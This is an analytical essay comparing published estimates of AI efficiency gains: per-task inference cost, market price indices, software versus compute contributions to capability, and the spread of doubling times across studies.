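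Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so they use more tokens. If the price per token falls 40-fold while the tokens per task grow fivefold, the cost per task falls only eightfold. In Scher's pair of Alibaba models, the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B costs about the same per token as Qwen2.5-72B, but it was more expensive to run because its output was seven times as long.

Even so, the newer model probably used less compute per task. Only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active for each token (the "A3B" in its name), while the older model uses all 72 billion. It used seven times as many tokens, but each took about a twenty-fourth of the operations, so the total would be about 0.3 times the older model's compute. This rough estimate ignores memory and the extra work of handling long texts, but it shows that even a correct cost per task can be a poor guide to running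 efficiency.

Gundlach and colleagues give two other reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They had far more models per benchmark, and their data begin later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. The second reason is doubtful because Epoch AI found the fastest falls in the most recent year of its data.

### The whole market and the completed task

The typical price can fall less than the cheapest price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for the whole market by regressing listed prices on capability and month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and half of it came in February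 and September 2025. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Dividing 1.7 by Epoch AI's hardware figure would leave a factor of only 1.1 for software and markups together. That small factor probably reflects how companies set prices more than how software improved. The index counts every listing equally, regardless of how many people use it. In a subset of 56 models with usage data for 2025, prices fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted listings by use. The estimate also depends on the capability scale. Removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one statistical treatment it lowered the yearly fall from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold.

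Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but even the direction of the trend is uncertain. One series, starting in April 2025, rises by 36% a year. Another, starting in September 2025, more than doubles each year, and a third, starting in March 2026, falls by 38% a year. The interval for each series includes zero change. The November 2026 revision of the paper withdraws the per-task result of the August version. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months.

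He also counted only output tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that coding agents, which reread their accumulated notes and files at each step, read far more text than they write. Their token use varies widely even between runs, and using more tokens doesn't reliably make them more successful. A single count of output tokens would measure the cost of such work poorly.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI did include token use in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), which tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. They estimate that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In an example from Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question at a fixed accuracy fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months. Zhu's task prices can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate because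 they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

The cost falls fastest when a capability is new. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, it falls by 66% in a quarter at first and by 32% in a quarter two years later. If those rates held for a full year, the cost would fall about 75-fold and 4.7-fold, respectively. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive, though they did not test this. If they are right, the later rate is the better guide to running efficiency. Dividing 4.7 by Epoch AI's hardware figure gives 3.2, the same as Gundlach and colleagues' figure for GPQA Diamond. That could be a coincidence, since software gains may also slow as a capability ages.

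### The rising cost of the best models

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The range is imprecise because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. This rise is compatible with the falling cost of fixed performance. If the price of running a model falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times more computation, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

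Some of the progress in benchmark scores came from spending more on each answer. Among the models in the main sample, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the benchmark fixed. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, progress slowed by less than a fifth. The researchers suggest that models improved at mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

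Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that a new capability may not stay expensive, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls so quickly. On a fixed stock of chips, though, only the part of that fall due to software helps. If a new frontier model needs ten times as much compute per task as its predecessor, the same chips can complete only a tenth as many tasks. If running efficiency then improves 3.2-fold a year, it will take about two years before those chips can complete as many tasks with a model of the new ability as they did with the old model.

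## The capability gained from a fixed training budget

Measuring how much more capability a fixed training budget yields each year is harder than measuring how far the cost of an existing capability has fallen, because the developers of the best models keep raising their budgets. A new record model usually has better software and more training compute than the last one, and its score reflects both. To isolate the effect of software, a researcher has to estimate how capable the new model would have been with the old model's compute.

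On the scaling curve C = k log F + b, the capability of the best models grows each year by

k × (yearly increase in log F) + Δb

The product of the slope k and the growth in compute is the capability gained from extra compute, and Δb is the capability gained at a fixed training budget. Benchmarks measure the total gain. The growth in compute is less certain because many companies don't disclose it, and k is the least certain.

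### Separating software from compute

The main estimate by Ho and colleagues takes three steps:

1. Measure the slope k within a family of models that share a training recipe.
2. Use k to subtract the effect of compute from every model's capability, which leaves b = C − k log F.
3. Plot b against release date for the models that were the most capable when they came out. The slope of this line is Δb.

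Three model families had enough data to estimate k, all from Meta and with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units. That is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Covering the whole distance with compute alone would take about 500 times as much.

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model, because their own training compute doesn't fully account for what they can do. Among the remaining frontier models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives a roughly 6-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. They also repeated the third step with the most compute-efficient models, those with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. For these models, the compute needed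 fell about 9-fold a year.

The result changes a great deal with the slope:

| Source of the slope | k | Gain at a fixed budget (units a year) | Yearly fall in compute at a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× |
| All models with a compute estimate | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× |
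| One regression on compute and date | about 0.12 (implied) | 0.37 | 20× |

Using the slope fitted to all models raises the estimate for the most compute-efficient ones from 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold a year. That slope is probably too steep, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so part of it reflects the better software. It is also hard to separate the two effects in the single regression in the last row. Adding distilled models and a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, hardly changes the main result, which remains about 5-fold a year.

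A low k raises the estimated cost decline in two ways. Less of the frontier's gain is attributed to compute, so Δb is larger, and the conversion then divides Δb by a smaller number. Only the first effect changes the fixed-budget gain, which is why that gain varies by less than a factor of two in the table while the cost decline varies by more than a factor of seven. A researcher who is unsure of the slope can therefore be more confident about the yearly gain in capability than about the yearly saving in compute. The gain is still imprecise for other reasons, such as the small number of frontier models. With the Llama 2 slope, its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.47.

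Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 has such a low slope. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, suggest a reason for a similar flattening in their own data: Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter, which may not have been the best use of compute. This can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also gave every size of Llama 2 the same amount of text, and Llama 2 has the steepest slope of the three families.

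The growth of training compute provides a check on the main estimate. Frontier capability rose by a total of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Subtracting 0.297 for software leaves 0.253 for compute, and exp(0.253/0.168) is 4.5, which implies that frontier training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a rate close to this, about 5-fold a year for the largest training runs. On these estimates, software accounts for 54% of the capability gain. But the models trained with the most compute have not always been the most capable, and the training compute of the most capable models has recently grown much more slowly.

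### Models with the same training compute

Ho and colleagues also tried to observe the gain directly. They chose a training budget and collected the models that used within a factor of √2 of it, starting with one that was at the frontier when it came out. They kept each later model that was more capable than any before it at that budget, and fitted a line if they had at least three points. The table groups their 19 budgets into five clusters:

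| Centres of the budget ranges (FLOP) | Models in each range | Yearly gains (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23.05 to 10^23.25 | 6 to 7 | 1.6, 0.9, 0.4 |
| 10^23.55 to 10^24.05 | 4 to 7 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 10^24.45 to 10^24.95 | 6 to 10 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 |
| 10^25.25 to 10^25.45 | 5 to 9 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 10^26.55 to 10^26.65 | 3 | 1.2, 1.2 |

The median gain is about 0.4 units a year. With k at 0.168, that equals an 11-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, close to the median 10-fold fall that Ho and colleagues estimated from their bands of fixed capability. The agreement is modest evidence, because both sets of estimates are widely scattered and neighbouring ranges share most of their models.

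In seven of the 19 ranges, capability at a fixed budget rose faster than frontier capability, even though frontier budgets were growing. This can happen for a while at small budgets because models trained on them start out less capable. At the largest budgets, the faster rise is more likely to be noise. Both values of 1.2 come from ranges with only three models, so they are weak evidence that software helps large training runs more. Ho and colleagues say they don't have the data to test this.

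GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, the two OpenAI models mentioned earlier, allow a comparison over a longer period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses older GPT models without reasoning to estimate how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute. It then uses that relationship to infer how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, and arrives at an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of between 32 and about 3,000.

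The two models used nearly equal compute, so the comparison shows that software improved without any need to subtract the effect of a larger budget. The slope matters only for converting the improvement into a compute saving. However, GPT-3's budget was among the largest in the world in 2020 and was small by 2025. The comparison shows how much more capability a small budget now produces, at a time when the developers of small models can learn from much larger ones. It gives no direct evidence about how much capability a 2025 frontier budget would produce a year later.

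### How much of the frontier's progress compute explains

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson reach a very different conclusion about the frontier in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adjusted for random guessing. They then fitted the regression

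logit(score) = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(F) + δ + ν + ε

F is training compute, calculated from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The term δ is the progress all developers share, and takes one value for each of three periods. The term ν is a developer's constant advantage, and ε is what the other terms leave unexplained for an individual model. This equation resembles that of Ho and colleagues, with β_c in place of k and the last three terms in place of b.

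The estimate of β_c is 0.789, and δ rises by 0.692 between the first period, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which begins in July 2024. That rise would lift a score of 50% to 67% with no extra compute. It is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, which is about 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of the two periods. The value of δ had already risen by 0.702 by the middle period, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that.

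The figure of 7.5 also leaves out much of what developers learn and keep private. Because ν is constant over time, private improvements during the period end up mostly in ε. Developers differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft is about 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, after adjusting for date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

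Mertens and colleagues use the regression to compare the best model of the first period with the best of the last. They make a similar comparison for small models that score at least 15%:

| | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Change due to compute (log-odds) | +2.9 | −1.4 |
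| Change due to shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Change due to the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Change due to the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the small models from major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold while the score rose slightly. Including small developers raises the reduction to nearly 8,000-fold, though Mertens and colleagues don't show the data behind that result. Nvidia made Minitron by pruning and distilling a larger model, and the 10^21.4 FLOP figure excludes the compute used to train that larger model.

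At the frontier, extra compute accounts for more than the entire gain. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. That percentage is a share of a frontier model's total score and depends on the chosen baselines, so the changes in the table are easier to interpret. By either measure, software's share is much smaller than the 54% implied by Ho and colleagues.

The result depends heavily on GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published its training compute, and the regression's figure of 10^27.6 FLOP comes from rough estimates on LifeArchitect.ai. Other accounts suggest a much lower figure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT generation used roughly 100 times the compute of the previous one, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP and implies about 10²⁵ for GPT-4. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* reports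 that GPT-4.5 used 10 times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, so its total would be around 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the regression's figure.

With 10²⁶ FLOP and the same slope, compute would contribute about 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds, or two thirds of the gain. The individual model's contribution of −1.3 would shrink almost to zero. GPT-4.5 may look unusually inefficient in the published version mainly because its compute is too high in the data.

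Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period, and again found that compute contributed most. But they put DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 16 times Epoch AI's figure for the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Their estimate matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of the model's parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token. Counting only the active parameters gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the same slope, that increase accounts for only about a quarter of the improvement in score.

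The slope also differs between small and large models. When Mertens and colleagues restricted the regression to the 61 largest models from major developers, β_c fell from 0.789 to 0.467, and δ for the last period was 0.799. Those two numbers imply that shared progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 50, instead of 7.5. As in the estimates by Ho and colleagues, a flatter slope changes the reduction in compute far more than the gain at a fixed budget. In a separate test, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the slope over time. If GPT-4.5 used 10²⁶ FLOP and the flatter slope is right, compute explains about 40% of the frontier gain. This is a rough estimate, because correcting the data would also change the regression.

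Results on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, give some support to the original conclusion. Compute explains about three quarters of frontier performance on this benchmark. However, the main sample excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because Mertens and colleagues couldn't count the compute these models use when they answer. They report that frontier progress depends less on scale when these models are included, though scale remains the largest factor. The sample also ends in March 2025, when reasoning models had only begun to replace non-reasoning models.

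### Better models without larger training runs

If nearly all progress at the frontier came from compute, it should have slowed when the best models stopped using much more compute. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had previously increased it about 100-fold with each full generation.

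Capability grew faster during this period. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI estimates that its Capabilities Index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues with different units. More recently, Epoch AI has found a linear trend of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The regression by Mertens and colleagues covers only models without reasoning.

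GPT-4 and GPT-5 give a rough estimate of the gain at a fixed budget. They are 1.05 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, and OpenAI released them about 2.4 years apart. If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, then extra compute contributed at most 0.39 units. Software contributed at least the other 0.66, or about 0.27 units a year. If GPT-5 used only three times GPT-4's compute, software's contribution rises to 0.36 units a year, and if it used the same amount, to 0.44. This range includes the main estimate of 0.297 and is far from consistent with compute driving 80–90% of frontier progress.

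Part of the improvement came from an opportunity that took little money to exploit and was available only for a limited time. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback or from practice on problems. The new reasoning techniques made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give similar performance, a roughly tenfold saving, though this varies by benchmark.

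Because post-training was such a small part of the total, developers could triple it with hardly any effect on the overall budget. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from a hundredth of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months, and tripling it again would then double the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected the fast growth to last little more than a year and OpenAI's next flagship model to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. So the gain measured in 2024 and 2025 may overstate what software can add each year once post-training takes up a large share of the budget.

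Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which covers experiments as well as final training runs, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 partly because it lacked the time and experimental compute to apply the new techniques at GPT-4.5's scale. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but designing it took more work.

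Epoch AI's 2026 review also notes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. It considers better data a more likely cause than algorithms whose benefits grow with scale, because those algorithms need larger training runs to deliver larger gains.

### If the growth of compute slows

Experiments use compute too, so slower growth in compute could also slow the software progress that raises capability at a fixed training budget. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker work out the consequences for the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

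Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency gained from software, and E is the compute used for experiments. The product A · C is effective compute, and F is a function. The exponent λ measures how strongly research responds to experimental compute, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

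Dividing the second equation by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. For this rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ. In the long run, software therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, then

growth of Y = s × [growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E]

When training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth of the time horizon. If only training compute stops growing, software keeps improving and the horizon keeps rising. If experimental compute also stops growing, software progress gradually comes to a halt. The capability gained from a fixed training budget therefore depends on growth in experimental compute.

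Whitfill and colleagues estimated s from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and got about 0.45. The relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, with some flattening at the top. From s and the observed trends, they calculate that software efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. At an unchanged training budget, this would multiply the time horizon by about 1.8 a year, compared with 3.3 for the actual trend. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for roughly half the growth, close to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 54%. Both estimates use Llama 3.1 for their slopes, so they aren't fully independent.

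Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown would delay a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. If the flattening at the top of the curve is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

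Adding human researchers to the model changes its results only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues let software progress depend on staff as well as experimental compute, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They don't model AI systems taking over the research. Their main model assumes that compute is the bottleneck, which rules out a runaway process in which AI improves its own software on existing hardware.

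The strict proportionality comes mostly from this assumption. From 2019 to 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates, but so did many other things, such as the number of researchers, so the historical data alone can't show which of these made software improve. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts a milder slowdown, because developers could respond to a shortage of compute by investing more in algorithms. Whether that works depends on how much researchers can discover without larger experiments. GPT-5 isn't clear evidence either way, because OpenAI's experimental compute grew while its final training run shrank.

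## How far the published doubling times differ

Two publications from 2026 give very different rates of software progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at 2- to 6-fold a year, a doubling time of 12 to 4.6 months. *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold a year, a doubling time of 7.6 to 2 months. Both describe the fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance, yet their upper ends differ tenfold. The choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement, because estimates also differ in the years they cover, the stages of training they count, and the benchmarks and models they use.

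### The estimates side by side

The table covers language models only. All the doubling times except the first are calculated from the yearly factor. Brackets show the researchers' intervals or ranges, or conversions of them. Some are 80%, 90% or 95% intervals and others are the lowest and highest of several estimates, so their widths are only roughly comparable. "Compute (statistical)" means the researchers estimated the effect of compute and subtracted it.

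| Estimate | Period | Held fixed | Yearly factor | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Loss on text prediction | 2.7× | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Compute (statistical) | 3.5× (2 to 37) | 6.6 (2.3 to 12) |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2020–2025 | Compute | 2× to 5× | 5.2 to 12 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 2023–2025 | Compute (statistical) | 5.9× (1 to 50) | 4.7 (2.1 to no progress) |
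| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 2023–2025 | Compute (statistical) | 9× (3 to 40) | 3.8 (2.3 to 7.6) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct median | 2023–2025 | Capability | 10× (2 to 400) | 3.6 (1.4 to 12) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct median | 2023–2025 | Compute | 11× (1.8 to 14,000) | 3.5 (0.9 to 14) |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | Index score | 16× | 3.0 |
| Scher, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Index score | 57× | 2.1 |
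| Scher, overall judgement | Recent years and the next | Capability | 20× (2 to 200) | 2.8 (1.6 to 12) |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | Compute (statistical) | 3.5× | 6.7 |
| Mertens and colleagues, small models, major developers | 2023–2025 | 15% on MMLU-Pro | At least 6× | At most 4.6 |
| Mertens and colleagues, small models, all developers | 2023–2025 | 15% on MMLU-Pro | At least 63× | At most 2.0 |
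| Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | Recent years | Capability | 10× (2 to 50) | 3.6 (2.1 to 12) |
| *The Price of Progress*, running efficiency | 2024–2025 | GPQA Diamond score | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 19) |

Small differences in the last column mean little. Other papers often round the first row's estimate. Gundlach and colleagues quote it as 8 months, or 2.83 times a year, and many others say "3 times a year", which is 7.6 months. That rounding shifts the doubling time by 0.8 months, almost as much as the difference between the Rosetta Stone paper's doubling times for the most capable and the most efficient models.

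### Comparisons within one data set

Ho and colleagues applied all four of their methods to the same collection of scores and compute estimates, so differences in period and benchmark have little effect on the comparison. The doubling time is 4.7 months for the most capable models and 3.8 months for the most compute-efficient ones, a difference of 0.9 months. The most compute-efficient models largely determine how much a developer must spend to catch up.

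The slope of the scaling curve matters much more than the choice between these two groups:

| Source of the slope | Most capable models | Most efficient models |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5× (5.2 months) | 8× (4.0 months) |
| Llama 2 | 4× (6.0 months) | 4× (6.0 months) |
| Llama 3.1 | 20× (2.8 months) | 30× (2.4 months) |
| All models with a compute estimate | 2.7× (8.4 months) | 3.5× (6.6 months) |

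The doubling times differ by at most 1.8 months within a row, but by more than four months within a column. If Ho and colleagues had fitted the slope to all models, they would have got 8.4 months, the same as the 2024 study of pre-training.

Their two direct estimates are even closer together, at 3.6 months for a fixed capability and 3.5 for a fixed budget. The second figure depends on the slope used to convert 0.4 units a year into a compute saving. It would be 2.5 months with the Llama 3.1 slope and 4.2 with the Llama 2 slope. The two medians would agree exactly if the slope were 0.4/ln 10, or 0.174. This is very near the 0.168 that Ho and colleagues measured within model families, which is mildly reassuring about the slope.

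The gap looks much larger in the data of Mertens and colleagues. Shared progress of 7.5-fold over the 19.5 months between the midpoints of their first and last periods gives a doubling time of 6.7 months. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold falls at the 15% threshold are harder to date. A model first passed the threshold in January 2023 and the sample ends in March 2025, so the falls took at most 26 months, but the paper doesn't give a release date for Minitron 4B, the small model at the end of the 50-fold fall. The doubling times are therefore at most 4.6 months for the 50-fold fall and 2.0 months for the 8,000-fold fall.

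Most of the difference between 7.5 and 50 comes from comparing models from two companies. The 50-fold fall is between a Google model and an Nvidia one, and the regression coefficients imply that Nvidia was about ten times as efficient as Google throughout the sample. Without that lead, the fall would be about fivefold, or closer to sevenfold after allowing for the newer model's slightly higher score, which is about the same as shared progress. Nvidia's lead may reflect help from larger models, since Minitron is a distilled model, but it isn't a rate of improvement over time. The 8,000-fold figure probably has a similar problem, because it includes many small developers whose efficiency varies widely.

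Even the estimate of shared progress depends on which models are in the regression. The implied doubling time is 3.4 months for the 61 larger models from major developers and 25 months for the 61 smaller ones, where the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The standard errors are too large to conclude much from this difference, though one might have expected the smaller models to show the shorter doubling time if software made catching up faster than advancing the frontier.

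The published decomposition gives no doubling time for the frontier, because its three software terms add up to −0.3 log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which would mean that software got worse. Replacing the disputed compute figure for GPT-4.5 with 10²⁶ FLOP, and keeping the same slope, changes the sum to about +0.9. This is equivalent to 13 times the compute over about 19 months, a doubling time of roughly five months. Whether the gap between the frontier and the 15% threshold in this data set is huge or almost zero therefore depends on a single uncertain compute estimate.

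### Why the studies disagree

Among the main estimates, the doubling times furthest apart are 8.4 months, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, and two to three months, from Scher. Both estimates measure the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so the choice of measure can't explain the gap.

Much of the difference may come from the period each estimate covers. Ho and colleagues estimate that the growth of frontier capability, measured on their scale, rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. If extra compute contributed 0.253 units a year throughout, as their average figures imply, software contributed about 0.10 units a year before April 2024 and 0.44 afterwards, which converts to doubling times of 14 months and 3.2 months. This is a rough calculation, and the acceleration itself is uncertain. It fell just short of their twofold threshold, and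 their detection method gave false positives 38% of the time in simulated data without any acceleration. Still, an estimate that ends in 2023 could be right for its own period but give much too long a doubling time for 2025.

Post-training is another likely cause, because the older study counts only pre-training. Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold saving to early reasoning models, which is 2.5-fold a year when spread over the two and a half years of Scher's data. Multiplying that by the older study's 2.7 gives 6.8-fold a year, a doubling time of 4.4 months, which is much closer to Scher's median of 3.0. Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training improves 3-fold a year would give about 4.0 months, but Anthropic published no reasoning behind it. Reasoning models arrived after April 2024, so the effects of period and post-training overlap, and it would be wrong to correct for both in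 full.

Tuning models to benchmarks could make recent progress look faster than it is. To test this, Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that major labs had reported in their own publications and once from benchmarks that none of them had. The first estimates were 0.12 units higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. At the study's usual slope, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of compute. If the whole difference had built up over two and a half years, removing it would lower the estimated rate of progress from 5.9-fold a year to about 4.4-fold and lengthen the doubling time from 4.7 to 5.6 months. Tuning could matter, but on this evidence it wouldn't account for most of the measured progress.

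The kind of ability being tested makes a larger difference. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures capability per parameter instead of per unit of training compute. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual questions to estimate the size of closed models, this density doubles about every 3.5 months on reasoning benchmarks. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend, accuracy on the factual questions would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of equal size. Across 100 open-weight models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not significantly different from zero. Taken at face value, that increase implies a doubling time of almost three years. The table leaves these rates out because they concern model size, but they suggest that no single doubling time covers every capability.

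The choice of models accounts for much of the remaining difference. Scher's mean and median come from the same data but differ by 0.9 months, mainly because of one threshold. Threshold methods also track record-setting models, while regressions describe something closer to the average model.

Combining the estimates doesn't remove these differences. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools one estimate of running efficiency with three based on training. The result is a gain of 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The 2.5-fold figure implies a doubling time of 9.0 months, two and a half times as long as Ho's best guess implies. However, the pooled estimate is meant to describe running efficiency, while Ho's describes training.

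### What the best guess describes

Ho's 10-fold a year is a fixed-capability cost decline for all training compute, and its 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold includes nearly every central estimate in the table. Ho himself finds the estimate hard to reconcile with how similar the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 look. The two models came out almost six years apart, so at 10-fold a year the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient. At 2.7-fold a year, the factor would be under 400. He suggests that much of the gain came from better data and that some improvements save more compute at larger scales.

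With a slope of 0.168, his guess of a 10-fold annual decline converts to a capability gain of 0.39 units a year at a fixed budget. That is about 70% of the 0.55 units by which frontier capability rose each year, which is possible but leaves a smaller role for compute than Ho and colleagues' main estimate does.

Higher rates soon become impossible to convert this way. If extra compute had contributed nothing, software would have supplied all 0.55 units, equivalent to a 26-fold decline. The faster pace since April 2024 raises that maximum to about 60-fold. Frontier developers did use more compute over these years, so Scher's weighted mean of 57 almost certainly doesn't describe software progress at the frontier, unless the true slope is much flatter than 0.168. It could still describe the decline in the cost of catching up.

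The gap is small in Ho and colleagues' like-for-like comparisons. Their direct medians for the two measures differ by 0.1 months of doubling time. The most capable and the most efficient models differ by 0.9 months in the main estimates, and by at most 1.8 months with the other slopes in the table. But the main estimate runs from 1- to 50-fold for the most capable models and from 3- to 40-fold for the most efficient, ranges so wide that the data can't distinguish no gap from a several-fold one. The statistical estimates also assume parallel scaling curves. If new methods help large training runs more than small ones, the two measures could be much further apart than these estimates indicate.

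## Algorithms that help more at larger scale

The conversions between the two measures rely on parallel scaling curves, and a method that makes the curve steeper breaks that assumption. Suppose an old method and a new one both score 0 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old method and 12 with the new one.

A budget of 10²⁵ FLOP is seven tenfold steps above the start, so the old method scores 70 and the new one 84. The new method needs only 70/12, or 5.83, steps to score 70. That is 1.17 fewer steps than the old method needs, or about 15 times less compute (10^1.17). The old method would need 8.4 steps to score 84, which is 1.4 more than the new method needs, or about 25 times more compute (10^1.4).

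| Budget (FLOP) | Old score | New score | Saving at the old score | Extra compute the old method needs for the new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 10²¹ | 30 | 36 | 3.2× | 4.0× |
| 10²⁵ | 70 | 84 | 15× | 25× |
| 10²⁷ | 90 | 108 | 32× | 63× |

With parallel curves, the last two columns would show the same number in every row. Here, for a budget C, the saving at the old score is (C/10¹⁸)^(1/6), while the extra compute needed for the new score is (C/10¹⁸)^(1/5). The two published definitions of compute-equivalent gain therefore give different answers for the same method. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the definition that starts from the old model gives 15 and the one that starts from the improved model gives 25. The capability gain also grows with the budget, from 6 points at 10²¹ FLOP to 14 at 10²⁵, so a test on small models would understate the gain at the frontier.

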